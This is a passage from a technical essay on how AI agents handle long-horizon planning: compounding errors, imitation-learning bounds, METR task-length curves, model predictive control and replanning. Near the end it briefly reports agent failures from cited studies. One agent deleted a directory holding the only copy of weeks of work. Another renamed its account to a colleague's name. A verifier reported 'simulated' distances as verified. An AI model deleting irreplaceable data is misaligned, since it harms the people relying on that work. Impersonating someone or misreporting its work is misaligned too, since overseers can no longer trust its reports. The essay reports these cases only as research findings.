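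CICERO's planning was also less far-sighted than its results might suggest. It accounted for how messages would affect the current turn's moves, but not how they might affect relationships later in the game. The value model didn't take the conversation as an input, so an ally's resentment could affect a position's score only if it led to moves that changed the board. Ignoring these longer-term effects may do little harm in games that end within two hours, but it would probably harm a firm that dealt with the same suppliers for ten years.

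### Scoring a game that nobody can finish

Both programs relied heavily on prediction, which supplied CICERO's model of its opponents and most of AlphaGo's proposed moves, but their scores came from finished games. AlphaGo's value network alone used 30 million games. A firm would need 300 million years to run that many ten-year plans one after another, so a planner for long-term strategy needs another way to score its end states.

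A language model can write the scoring rule. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game and records of five random games, and had it write a simulator in Python. A search program then used the simulator to choose moves. It beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly in nine of ten games, four of which the researchers had invented for the purpose. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduced the effect in Connect Four, where search won 29–1 against the model that had written the simulator.

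Lehrach and colleagues could check the simulator step by step against the recorded games and send the errors back for repair. This worked well except in gin rummy, where roughly a fifth of the checks still failed after 500 calls to the model. They couldn't check the value functions this way, "since there is no ground truth to compare to", so they generated several and picked the best by tournament, which again requires playing games to the end. The generated value functions clearly helped in a bargaining game but made no noticeable difference in most of the others, where the search could reach the end of the game.

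Another option is to learn to predict the score directly. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) does this for machine-learning engineering agents, using a model that estimates an action's reward before the agent runs it. Training the model requires results from actions that agents have already run, but its estimates can reduce the number of trials needed later.

A language model could also act as judge, without using any outcomes, but the evidence is discouraging. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, a judge with 235 billion parameters sometimes gave high scores even when a much smaller model's predictions showed no real understanding of the environment. Those predictions covered only the next state, and judging the state of a company in year ten is probably no easier.

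### A language-model agent that looks one step ahead

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates prediction from scoring in an agent with a learned world model. The experiment used a four-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld's simulated household tasks. At each step, the agent proposed four actions. The world model predicted what the agent would observe after each one, and a value function, the *critic*, estimated the chance of eventually completing the task from there. The agent took the action with the highest estimate, then repeated the process.

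| How the agent chose its action | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| One proposal, no comparison | 54.4 |
| Majority vote among four proposals | 56.9 |
| Critic, with an untrained world model | 61.7 |
| Critic, with a trained world model | 66.4 |
| Critic, with the true next state | 70.4 |

Looking ahead with the trained world model raised the success rate 9.5 points above that of a majority vote, compared with 13.5 points when the agent used true next states. Training the world model accounted for 4.7 of the 9.5 points. With the same critic and proposals, better one-step predictions could apparently add only about four more points, and the agent would still fail almost 30% of its tasks. Most of the benefit came from judging states in which the task was still unfinished. When the agent departed from the majority vote only for an action that would complete the task at once, it succeeded 59.5%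 of the time, even with true next states.

The critic was trained on real final results, since every task ended in success or failure within 40 steps, but it still ranked actions fairly poorly. Gao and colleagues continued the task three times from the state each action led to, and found that the critic had ranked only 57% of 195 pairs of actions correctly. But it ranked 11 of the 12 pairs correctly where one action always led to success and the other never did. Twelve pairs is a very small sample, but a rough score may be good enough if most choices hardly matter and the score is right about the few that do.

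More worryingly, the world model predicted only 26% of observations exactly when they revealed new objects, such as the contents of a closed cupboard, compared with 99.7% when they followed from what the agent had already seen. A company entering a new market mostly faces things it can't infer from what it has already seen.

Gao and colleagues also used the comparisons to train the policy. One round of this training, with no task reward, raised the policy's own success rate from 57.1% to 65.3%, whereas training on majority votes left it at 56.9%. In their full method, the agent uses the world model only during training. The agent reached 87.5% on ALFWorld, compared with 63.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning with a similar amount of real interaction. Each training round included 256 complete task attempts, and their results determined how much weight the critic's comparisons received.

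In the one-step experiment, the agent did not choose whether to look ahead or how to use the result. An agent that can consult a world model at any time must make both choices, and *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) argues that current agents are bad at this. Some of the gain from search may therefore come simply from forcing the agent to compare its options every time.

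## How errors grow when steps are chained

An agent that looks one step ahead uses each prediction once, but a ten-year plan needs a long chain of predictions and actions, each starting where the last one ended. Whether the chain stays on course depends on how often single steps go wrong and how each mistake affects later steps.

### The simplest model

Suppose every step of a task comes out right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the task. The chance of completing H steps is then p multiplied by itself H times, or p^H. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms gives the length that an agent completes with probability s:

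H_s = ln(s) / ln(p).

An agent that gets each step right with probability p = 0.99 has an even chance of completing about 69 steps in a row. At p = 0.999, it has an even chance of completing about 693. But if the agent with p = 0.999 has to complete the whole chain 99% of the time, it can manage only about ten steps.

The model assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. If errors are not independent, the success rate on long tasks can be higher or lower. For example, if the agent makes an error at every step in 1% of runs and makes none in the other 99%, its accuracy per step is still 99%, but it completes tasks of any length 99% of the time.

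Yann LeCun used this kind of reasoning against language models on a 2023 slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time and takes its own earlier tokens as input. If each token had a 1% chance of making the answer irreparably wrong, a 1,000-token answer would be right about once in 23,000 attempts. But most badly chosen words do no lasting harm, and a model that writes out a calculation can correct a wrong line. The argument therefore holds only if irreparable errors are fairly common.

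Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same formula. When the per-step accuracy p is close to 1, the task length that has a 50% chance of being completed without error is roughly 0.69/(1 − p) steps, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Raising accuracy from 98.9% to 99.5% increases that length from 64 steps to 128, but would look like stagnation on a test of single steps.

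For long-term strategy, this works only if training can reduce the errors at every step that matters. Suppose a plan has 120 monthly steps, and practice makes 110 of them perfect, but the ten that nobody can check still succeed only 90% of the time. The whole plan then succeeds 35% of the time, and more practice on the other 110 steps won't raise that figure.

### Random errors and bias

Many errors push some quantity away from its forecast without ruining the plan outright. Suppose a firm forecasts its cash month by month, starting each forecast from the last. If the monthly errors are independent and have a typical size of σ, overestimates partly cancel underestimates, and the typical total error after H months is σ√H. A constant monthly bias of b adds up to bH. Random errors of £10,000 a month typically come to £100,000 after 100 months, while a bias of £10,000 a month comes to £1 million.

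Even a small bias eventually adds up to more than the random errors do. A bias of £1,000 a month, a tenth of the size of the random errors, matches their combined effect after about 100 months. It is also hard to detect, because the average of 100 monthly errors is uncertain by about £1,000. By the usual standard of two standard errors, the firm would need around 400 months of records to distinguish the bias from chance.

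A model trained on the accounts of thousands of similar firms could find the same bias from one month of each firm's accounts. Dense feedback therefore works well for removing biases that show up in next month's figures, but not biases about things like reputation, which those figures don't measure.

These growth rates assume that errors only add up. In some systems, each step also multiplies the existing error by a factor a. If each step adds a constant bias b, the total error levels off at 10b when a = 0.9, but passes 100,000b within 100 steps when a = 1.1. Chaotic systems such as the weather amplify errors this way. Interest also amplifies the shortfalls that a firm covers by borrowing, but more slowly.

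### Imitating an expert

When an agent learns by predicting an expert's actions, its mistakes can also take it to states the expert never visited. Researchers call this kind of training *behaviour cloning*, and next-token prediction on human text is a special case.

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved a bound on how much loss a learner's errors can add. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the bound and offers a remedy. Suppose the learner picks a different action from the expert with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the learner's expected total loss then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, because the learner has about T chances to make its first mistake, each with probability ε, and after that mistake it may incur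 the maximum loss at each of the remaining steps, at most T in all.

Some problems are this bad. Suppose each correct output is a 0 or a 1 that depends on the output before it, so one mistake makes all later outputs wrong until a second mistake cancels it. With ε = 0.1% and 100 steps, a model that is always given the correct previous output makes 0.1 mistakes on average. When it is given its own previous output instead, a worst-case formula that Ross and colleagues quote gives about 4.7 mistakes.

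Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), first trains the learner on the expert's demonstrations. It then runs the learner, records the states it reaches, and has the expert label each one with the action to take. It adds these labeled states to the training data, retrains the learner and repeats the process, so that the learner gets practice in the situations its own mistakes create.

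With enough rounds of this, the extra cost is at most about uTε, plus a constant. Here ε is the error on the states the learners reach, and u is the most one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only linearly with T. With T = 100, ε = 0.1% and u = 5, the bound is 0.5 plus the constant, compared with 10 for plain imitation. If one wrong action can do permanent damage, u can be as large as T and the bound becomes quadratic again.

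DAgger is attractive for learning strategy because the expert can answer without waiting for an outcome. For example, a retired executive could say what she would do in year seven of a plan that had gone badly. However, the learner first has to reach year seven, in reality or in a good simulation, and it is trained only to agree with the executive, who may be wrong.

### Imitation without a horizon penalty

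Much of the quadratic growth turns out to depend on how the learner trains. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, the same loss that language models use. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, they prove that the learner's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n,

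with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and R is the largest possible total reward. The horizon doesn't appear. With R = 1, a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.014, whether the task has ten steps or 10,000.

The proof counts whole runs instead of single steps. Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, both pass through the same states, so the chance that a run contains a disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting. A run with a disagreement loses at most R, however many mistakes follow. The logarithmic loss adds up to the negative log-probability of the whole sequence, so minimising it directly limits the chance of any disagreement.

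The result has several conditions:

- The learner's set of policies must include the expert's.
- The total reward must stay within a fixed range. If each step can pay up to 1, then R = H and the shortfall grows in proportion to the horizon.
- The learner must use the same parameters at every step, as transformers do. Otherwise, ln|Π| grows with the horizon too.
- The expert must not act randomly. With a random expert, the shortfall shrinks with √n instead of n, and if every step carries a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with H².

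Under these conditions, querying the expert as DAgger does can't improve the guarantee in general. In experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the performance gap between the cloned policies and the expert did not widen as the horizon grew.

This is compatible with the p^H model, which holds per-step accuracy fixed. Foster and colleagues instead hold the number of demonstrations fixed, and longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from, so per-step accuracy can rise with the horizon. However, each demonstration has to show an expert carrying out the entire task, so the result gives no guarantee for a ten-year plan if the learner has seen only one-month extracts.

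### When the learner can't match the expert

A learner often can't represent the expert's policy, perhaps because it is too small or because the expert knew things that the record omits. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that the horizon penalty then returns. The paper measures the gap between two models by the squared Hellinger distance between their distributions over whole sequences. Even if the best available model is within ε² of the expert, next-token training can pick one whose gap is of order ε²H for sequences of H tokens. Ignoring constants, if the best model's gap is 0.0001 over 1,000 tokens, the chosen model's could be 0.1.

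Adjusting the loss can't fix this, since any objective that sums a separate loss for each token amplifies the error by a factor of order H in the worst case. The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this amplification, but the estimator that achieves this takes an impractical amount of computation. For a simplified class of language models, Rohatgi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can keep the factor constant.

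*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found a similar pattern in control tasks where the learner had to imitate an expert without observing the full state. Behaviour cloning got much worse as the horizon grew, and DAgger degraded less. The horizon had little effect in earlier experiments on similar tasks where the learner could match the expert, so the learner's inability to match the expert is probably a bigger cause than a shortage of data. This is a problem for learning strategy from company records, because executives act on private conversations and hunches that nobody writes down.

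Continuous actions cause a different problem. A learner can copy a chess move exactly, but its steering angle will always be slightly off, so it disagrees with the expert from the first step and the proof by whole runs no longer helps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these small errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a stable system, where disturbances die away on their own. The result applies if the expert and the learner both respond smoothly and without randomness, and the learner sees only demonstrations.

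The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. The learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it is in, and the corrections that keep one system stable make the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would imitate the expert poorly. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing and acting at random both led to larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy.

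This is a worst case. The walking robot that Foster and colleagues tested also had continuous actions, but it showed no horizon penalty. Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways to avoid this growth in error. The demonstrations can cover a wide enough spread of states, or the learner can use a more complex policy, such as one that commits to several actions at once, which roboticists call *action chunking*. According to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), chunks of k actions can reduce the growth from order 2^H to order (k + 1)^(H/k). For 40 steps and chunks of eight, that reduces it from about a trillion to about 59,000. Surprisingly, a policy that chooses each action from an out-of-date state does equally well by this measure.

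In practice, the effect of compounding errors depends heavily on the amount of training data. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) compared robot policies trained on 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 demonstrations. When the expert's actions depended only on the current state, compounding errors had a large effect only on policies trained on 100 demonstrations.

### Language models adding up numbers

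While the bounds describe what could happen to an imitator, Sinha and colleagues measured what happened when language models carried out a long chain of very easy steps. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter English words. On each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the total. The prompt contained the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so the models could fail only at carrying it out.

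The main test had seven open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without a mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant accuracy would have to be below about 95.5% per turn to produce that result, which doesn't fit a near-perfect first turn.

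Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This accuracy fell as the task went on. One possible reason is that models get worse as their input gets longer. Another is that models become more likely to make mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*.

To separate the effect of length from self-conditioning, they gave the models made-up histories with a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history had no errors, so length does some damage. It fell further as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, so scale had largely solved the problem of length, but errors in the history still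 made these models less accurate.

Sinha and colleagues suspect that next-token training causes self-conditioning. Training a model to continue text in the most likely way may lead it to follow a text full of mistakes with another mistake. Self-conditioning violates two assumptions of the p^H model, that errors are independent and that accuracy is constant.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect of earlier errors. The Qwen3 models that reasoned were about as accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier totals were all wrong or all right. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. They also didn't see their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have made each turn more independent. Hiding most of the history also helped models that didn't reason. Telling models to check their earlier answers was less effective, partly because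 some of them made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Reasoning also increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest open models at the time, handled no more than six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432 and GPT-5 handled 2,176. Under the p^H model, GPT-5's result corresponds to roughly one mistake in 9,750 steps. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Taking a majority vote among many short answers gave a much smaller gain, so the benefit seems to come from working through the steps in order.

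A running sum has one correct total at every step and requires no choices, so success on it is necessary for long tasks but far from sufficient. Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 48% of failures on ALFWorld's household tasks and 33% on WebShop's shopping tasks. They acknowledge that deciding which steps were wrong is subjective.

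### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that agents have a constant chance of failing in each minute of this human time, which is the p^H model with minutes as steps. In this model, an agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

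Under this model, the task length an agent can complete 80% of the time should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, of its half-life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured lengths were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that models' 80% lengths are four to six times shorter than their 50% lengths, whereas a constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter.

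People fit the model even less well. They completed about half the tasks that took an hour and a half, so with a constant failure rate they would complete 0.4% of 12-hour tasks. (Ord gives 6.25%, apparently by mistake.) They actually completed more than 20%. They may have been better at repairing mistakes, but Ord points out that averaging people of different ability would also produce a slower decline.

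In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted the success curve exp(−(t/c)^k), where t is the task's length and c sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if k = 1, falls over time if k < 1 and rises if k > 1. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people.

The difference matters most at high reliability. An agent with a half-life of ten hours and a constant failure rate could do tasks of almost nine minutes with 99% reliability. With k = 0.6, it could do tasks of only about 30 seconds at that reliability, but its chance of completing a 40-hour task would rise from about 6% to 20%. Ord considers these figures deeply uncertain because METR's own curve fits the data about equally well but gives a task length at 99% reliability 20 times longer than the new curve does.

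Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that these curves cannot show that the failure rate falls within a task. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate within each task, with a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half. It succeeds on about 71% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant rate, it would succeed on 6% of eight-hour tasks, but it actually succeeds on 25%, mostly the easier ones. The failure rate therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within each one. Zhao proves that even a rising rate within tasks could produce the curves that METR fits.

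Running the same task repeatedly can help show whether the failure rate is constant, rising or falling over the course of a task. If the rate is constant, a model is exactly as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as to succeed once at a comparable two-hour task. If the rate rises, success at the two-hour task is less likely, because the model is more likely to fail in the second hour than in the first. Zhao compared these two probabilities in METR's records and found no evidence of a falling rate for any model. The estimates pointed to a rising rate for all five of the strongest models in the older of two data sets.

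The evidence for a rising rate is weak. The rise appeared for nine of the ten strongest models in the newer data set, but for none of them when Zhao analysed tasks with measured human times separately from tasks with estimated ones. The method also assumes that repeated runs of a task are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Its most important assumption, that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer, can't be tested with METR's data. A rising rate might reflect compounding errors, as in the running sums, or only that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a person needs. To distinguish these explanations, Zhao suggests running agents repeatedly on shortened and full versions of the same task, and planting errors along the way.

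## Correcting course by observing and replanning

The formula p^H does not account for corrections, but an agent that works in a closed loop can correct many of its mistakes. Its success then depends less on the number of steps in the plan than on how far an error can grow before the agent notices it and acts.

### Model predictive control

Chemical plants and oil refineries rely on *model predictive control*, a closed-loop method for steering a system with an imperfect model. At each step, the controller observes the state and uses its model to find the sequence of actions over the next k steps with the lowest predicted cost. It carries out only the first action, discards the rest of the plan, observes the new state and plans again. Each plan is open loop because it relies on predicted states after the first step, but the overall method is closed loop because the controller replans from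 the observed state after every action.

Suppose a firm's unplanned debt, in millions of pounds, follows

x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t) + 1.

Here x(t) is the debt in year t, the factor 1.1 adds 10% interest, and u(t) is the planner's adjustment, which is negative when the firm repays. The final 1 is a yearly cost of £1 million that the planner doesn't know about. The firm starts with no debt, so the planner's model predicts that the debt will stay at zero if the firm does nothing.

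If the planner never checks, the debt after 20 years is 1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1¹⁹, or about £57 million. If it checks every five years and repays whatever it finds, with interest, the debt never gets above about £6.1 million. If it checks every year, the debt stays at £1 million. The planner uses the same wrong model in all three cases.

Replanning alone never removes the last £1 million, because the planner makes the same wrong forecast every year. But each check also reveals the £1 million gap between the predicted debt of zero and the actual debt. If the planner adds the missing cost to its model after the first check, the debt is back at zero a year later and stays there.

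### Four conditions for correction

Replanning works when the error appears in the planner's observations early enough to act on, the planner interprets them correctly, and the error can still be undone. A strategy can fail if any of these conditions is not met.

Suppose the hidden cost built up as debt in a subsidiary whose books the planner never saw. Yearly checks of the parent company would not help, and the debt would still reach £57 million. Similarly, if a drug company drops a compound that would have worked after a weak early trial, it will probably never find out.

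Other errors show up too late. An electricity company may learn that demand never rose only when its new power station opens, eight years after the decision to build. Late observations can also make corrections harmful. If the firm gets its accounts a year late and repays last year's debt with interest, it repays too little and then too much, and the swings roughly double in size every 15 years. Prediction can solve much of this problem. If the planner uses its model, which is still wrong, to estimate the current debt from the old figure and the repayments it has already made, the debt settles at £2.1 million.

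Whether the planner can undo an error often depends on how early it checks the results. Suppose the firm can repay at most £1.5 million a year. Once the debt passes £5 million, interest and the hidden cost add more than that each year, so the debt grows whatever the planner does. A planner that checks every year keeps the debt well below £5 million, but one that checks every five years finds a debt of £6.1 million and can no longer stop it from growing. A manufacturer that closes its only factory may also be unable to reverse its mistake if demand recovers after its skilled workers have found other jobs.

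Software agents can make irreversible mistakes too. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of weeks of computation, yet the run counted as a success. Checkpoints can make some of these mistakes reversible. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saved checkpoints of both the agent's context and its environment, so the agent could return to an earlier state with what it had learned since. This raised success rates. A company can't do the same because it can't return its market to an earlier state.

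Finally, the planner may misread what it sees. If it always underestimates the debt by £5 million, the true debt settles at £6.5 million while the planner thinks it owes £1.5 million. A firm that loses customers to a better product may blame a recession and wait for it to end. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) found a simpler misreading in language-model agents using an office chat program. Some clicked the wrong element, assumed they had opened a colleague's chat window despite explicit signs that they hadn't, and carried on with their plan.

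### How far ahead a replanning agent must look

A planner that can replan may not need to look very far ahead. Control theory gives fairly precise results for linear systems with quadratic costs. Suppose the firm's yearly cost is x² + u², so that both debt and large repayments are expensive. The best policy sets u to about −0.7x, which leaves 1.1 − 0.7 = 0.4 of any debt a year later. A shock of £1 million shrinks to £400,000 after one year and to about £10,000 after five.

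Let λ be the factor by which such effects shrink at each step. *The Power of Predictions in Online Control* (2020) proves that a controller with forecasts of the next k steps has an extra cost over T steps of order

λ^(2k) · T + 1,

compared with a controller that has forecasts all the way to the end. With λ = 0.4 and ignoring constants, looking four steps ahead keeps the first term below 1 for a task of 1,000 steps, and looking eight steps ahead does so for a task of a million. *Perturbation-based Regret Analysis of Predictive Control in Linear Time Varying Systems* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for systems whose rules change over time, where a lookahead proportional to log T is enough.

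This fading also explains why a crude long-range model may be enough. If the planner overestimates this year's unplanned cost by £1 million, this year's repayment changes by about £640,000. If it overestimates the cost ten years later by £100 million, this year's repayment changes by only about £6,000. The planner will have replaced the distant forecast many times before it matters. *On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions* (2021) proves that the effect of a forecast error falls exponentially with how far ahead the error lies.

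Looking further ahead can hurt performance when forecasts are poor. *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (2025) ran 100-step simulations and averaged each figure over only five runs. A lookahead of ten steps was too short. With very noisy forecasts, 20 steps worked best, and performance fluctuated and got worse as the lookahead increased from 30 to 100.

All this depends on deviations fading quickly. With λ = 0.99, they fade so slowly that the planner would have to look about 344 steps ahead in a 1,000-step task. *Analysis of unconstrained nonlinear MPC schemes with time varying control horizon* (2010) derives the necessary lookahead from how easily a controller can steer the system back to its target. *Bounded-Regret MPC via Perturbation Analysis* (2022) extends the guarantees to nonlinear systems with constraints, but only if forecast errors are small and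 the lookahead is long enough to keep the system near its best path.

*Horizon Adaptation for Nonlinear Model Predictive Controllers with guaranteed Degree of Suboptimality* (2011) points out that a controller may run into a dead end if nothing restricts where its short plans can end. In the debt example with limited repayments, any debt above £5 million is a dead end. A planner could avoid it without forecasting year ten by rejecting, for example, every plan that ends with a debt above £4 million.

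So a long-range model can be wrong about amounts as long as it is right about which states are traps. This gives some support to Christiano's idea that an agent can serve long-term goals by gathering flexible resources now, since spare cash lets a firm recover from larger mistakes. But someone has to identify the traps, and although a firm learns about insolvency from other firms' failures, it may have no comparable record for a new technology or a new kind of competitor.

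### Fixed and revised plans in language-model agents

Language-model agents adopted closed-loop control early. In ReAct, a 2022 method, a model alternates between written reasoning, actions and observations. In Inner Monologue, a robot system that Google researchers presented the same year, a language model planned using descriptions of the scene and reports of whether each action had succeeded. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) identifies ReAct as the origin of the now standard agent design, in which a model works from a growing log of its actions and observations.

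In some recent experiments, agents did much better when they revised their plans. Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Plan-and-Act*, used one model as a planner and another as an executor that turned the plan into clicks and typing. If the task is to follow the top contributor to a software project, the first plan can't include the contributor's name. A planner that revises the plan after each action can add the name once the executor has found it. With this replanning, the success rate on WebArena-Lite, a test of 165 web tasks, rose from 43.6% to 53.9% with a trained executor and from 29.6% to 44.2% with an untrained one. But the planner also received extra training on replanning examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of revising plans.

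*AEROS* (2026) reports an even larger gain for a simulated robot whose alignment step failed 30% of the time. Over 100 trials, a fixed plan succeeded 70% of the time, while replanning after each step always succeeded and took 0.7 extra steps on average. But a fixed plan would be expected to succeed 70% of the time if every alignment failure ruined it, and the robot could see each failure and try again. The task met all four conditions and took about four steps.

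Newer models also seem to benefit. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) tested a planning system that reconsiders its plan when a separate tool can't turn it into working controls. The full system beat every reduced version with all three models and reached 87.9% with GPT-5.

On harder web tasks, the advantage is less clear. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) ran planning agents five times each on 158 tasks that agents without a planning step had failed in all 25 attempts. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an agent that replanned at every step solved 9.5% of the tasks at least once, compared with 5.7% for an agent with a fixed list of subgoals. But on the tasks it solved at least once, the replanning agent succeeded in only 39% of runs, compared with 53% for the fixed plan. Multiplying these figures gives overall success rates of about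 3.7% for replanning and 3.0% for the fixed plan. With GPT-4.1-mini, the two methods tied. The replanning agents often got stuck in loops, lost track of their progress or marked subtasks as finished too early. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replanning, because the fixed plans came from a separate planner while the replanning agent both planned and acted.

### Replanning too often

*PilotRL* (2025) found that replanning at every step worked best for a trained model with eight billion parameters on BabyAI, a set of simple navigation tasks. Updating the plan every five steps instead reduced the model's success rate by 14.96%. But the model was trained with a new plan at every step, which probably put the other schedules at a disadvantage.

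In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern when they varied how often Llama-3.3-70B, without further training, planned in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft.

| When the agent planned | Average reward | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

The differences in reward are modest, but planning at every step scored lower than planning every four steps and used more than three times as many tokens. In a second test, in which agents searched for a route through a partly hidden graph, the agent that planned at every step backtracked most often. Paglieri and colleagues think this happened because it kept changing its plan.

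A planner can damage a sound plan by reacting to noise. Suppose a plan meets its monthly sales target on average but typically misses it by £10,000 through luck. If the planner adjusts each month's plan to cancel the previous month's miss, each result reflects two months' luck instead of one, and the typical miss rises to about £14,000. The firm's debt was worth correcting every year because it persisted and grew, whereas last month's luck has no effect on this month. A planner therefore has to judge whether a deviation will persist.

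Language models may be poor at correcting course. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) studied a game in which players adjust their numbers until the group reaches a target. People changed their numbers less often as the group neared the target, especially in larger groups, while the language models kept changing theirs and often overcorrected. The game is very different from running a company, but a strategist with the same habit would keep abandoning good plans.

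Agents can also have the opposite fault of sticking with a failing strategy. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave search agents a made-up record of work that had led to a dead end. This record reduced switching to a new strategy by 63.5 percentage points more than a neutral record of matched length did. The effect varied greatly between models, and some showed none.

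One remedy is to penalize changes of plan. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) predicts that, as planning takes less effort, an agent seeking the best plan will revise it at nearly every disturbance unless the system penalizes each change. Another remedy is to train the agent to judge when it needs a new plan. Paglieri and colleagues did this with an eight-billion-parameter model, first on examples of planning and then by reinforcement learning in the game. It scored 0.387, slightly above the best result of the much larger untrained model, with 85% fewer tokens. Without the examples, reinforcement learning produced a planning model that scored 0.210, below the 0.274 of a model that never planned. According to a language-model judge, even the successful agent completed only 20% of its plans within 15 steps and dropped another 41% for a good reason. It neither finished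 the remaining plans, about two in five, nor had good grounds to drop them.

### Errors that agents see and don't correct

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent in a simulated office had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

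Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs of systems of several agents. In 68 of them, evidence in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

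When the agents responded to a problem, they never fully removed the error. Typically, they changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the same loop returned in another form. Similarly, a planner in the debt example might change its repayment schedule every year but never recheck its figure for the debt. All of these runs had failed, so they can't show how often agents recover, and a language model annotated them.

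Rahman and colleagues analyzed 2,518 runs on coding, computer use and science, including successful ones. After a first mistake, agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the mistake. Coding agents often failed to notice their errors but recovered anyway, because the environment gave them a lot of feedback. Computer-use agents noticed their errors more often but stayed stuck, because they got less feedback about how to fix them.

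*When to Intervene?* (2026) found more encouraging results than Rahman and colleagues did. Agents recovered unaided from 54.8% of 1,202 errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% of 201 errors in web tasks. When they visibly recognised an error in a desktop task, they usually recovered within two steps. The results differ partly because *When to Intervene?* counts recovery from individual errors, while Rahman and colleagues count whether the whole task succeeded. The model also matters. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, later recovered from only 18.7% of its wrong steps in long tool-use tasks.

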